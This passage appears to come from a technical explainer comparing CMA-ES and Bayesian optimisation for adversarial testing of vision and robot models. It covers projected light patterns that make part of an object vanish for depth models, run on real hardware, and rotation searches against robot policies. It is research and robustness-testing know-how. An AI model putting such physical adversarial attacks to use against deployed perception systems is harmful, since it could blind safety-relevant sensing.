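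The strongest result came from running the search on the real projector and camera. A pattern optimised in simulation made the right half of a locker vanish in simulation, but it had much less effect when projected onto the real locker. A pattern optimised on the real equipment worked about as well in reality as the first had in simulation. This search measured the effects of surface colour, room light and camera noise directly, without a model of them.

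In another experiment, the attack succeeded against a small version of Depth Anything v2, a more recent depth model. Kusakabe and colleagues measured how much of the object remained on a scale from 1 (fully present) to 0 (gone), and the search reached 0.312. It took 1,700 generations of 32 candidates, or 54,400 projections, which would take about 15 hours at one second each. A cluster could evaluate a whole simulated generation at once, but a single projector has to show the patterns one after another.

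During a long search on real equipment, daylight can also change or the projector can warm up, so patterns from the first hour and the tenth are tested under different conditions. CMA-ES handles slow changes fairly well because it ranks only candidates from the same generation. But the program also saves the best pattern of the whole run, which it picks by comparing scores measured hours apart. Before reporting that pattern, the tester should project it again along with a few from late in the run.

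### Bayesian optimisation as the natural rival

Bayesian optimisation is the obvious alternative to CMA-ES for a search with two to four parameters and 500 slow evaluations. It uses a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to predict a score for every untested setting, with a standard deviation for the prediction's uncertainty. It then tests the most promising setting.

A common measure of promise is the *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a new result would exceed the best so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the largest slip in the cup test is 12 mm. For a lamp setting close to that one, the model predicts 12 mm with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. For a setting in an untested part of the rail, it predicts 10 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The expected improvement is 0.2 mm for the first setting and 0.8 mm for the second, so the method tries the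 second. CMA-ES would keep sampling near its mean, and it keeps no record of which parts of the rail are untested.

Bayesian optimisation also uses every earlier result, while standard CMA-ES discards each generation after the update. This should help most when evaluations are scarce, and in tests by Hamano and colleagues, a Bayesian method did perform best on one function when there were few evaluations. However, Bayesian optimisation relies on stronger assumptions. A standard Gaussian process assumes that nearby settings have similar scores, but a large failure bonus makes the score jump wherever a safe grasp turns into a drop. The tester can reduce this problem by modelling slip and the probability of a drop separately. CMA-ES does not need this change because it uses only the ranking of the candidates.

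The two methods also differ in how much their own computation grows with the number of evaluations. Fitting an exact Gaussian process to N results takes a number of operations proportional to N³. For Eva-VLA's 500 evaluations that is about 125 million, which takes a fraction of a second and is negligible next to a simulated robot task. For the projector's 25,200 evaluations it is about 16 trillion, and the model would also have to make predictions from thousands of colour values. Approximations exist, but sep-CMA-ES is much simpler for that problem. ITA, with 12 parameters and 4,000 evaluations, lies between these cases, and either method might work better.

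The main comparisons in these studies leave out Bayesian optimisation, so they can't show whether CMA-ES was the best choice for the number of runs allowed. A direct comparison on Eva-VLA's rotation test would give random search, CMA-ES and a Bayesian method 500 runs each on every task, then test one chosen rotation from each method in 50 fresh runs. Forty tasks would require 66,000 runs for one model, or about 46 days on a single machine at one minute per run. Ten tasks would take less than twelve days. Recording each method's chosen rotation after 50, 100 and 200 runs would also help, because a Bayesian method may be well ahead after 50 runs even if all three methods have found equally damaging rotations after 500.
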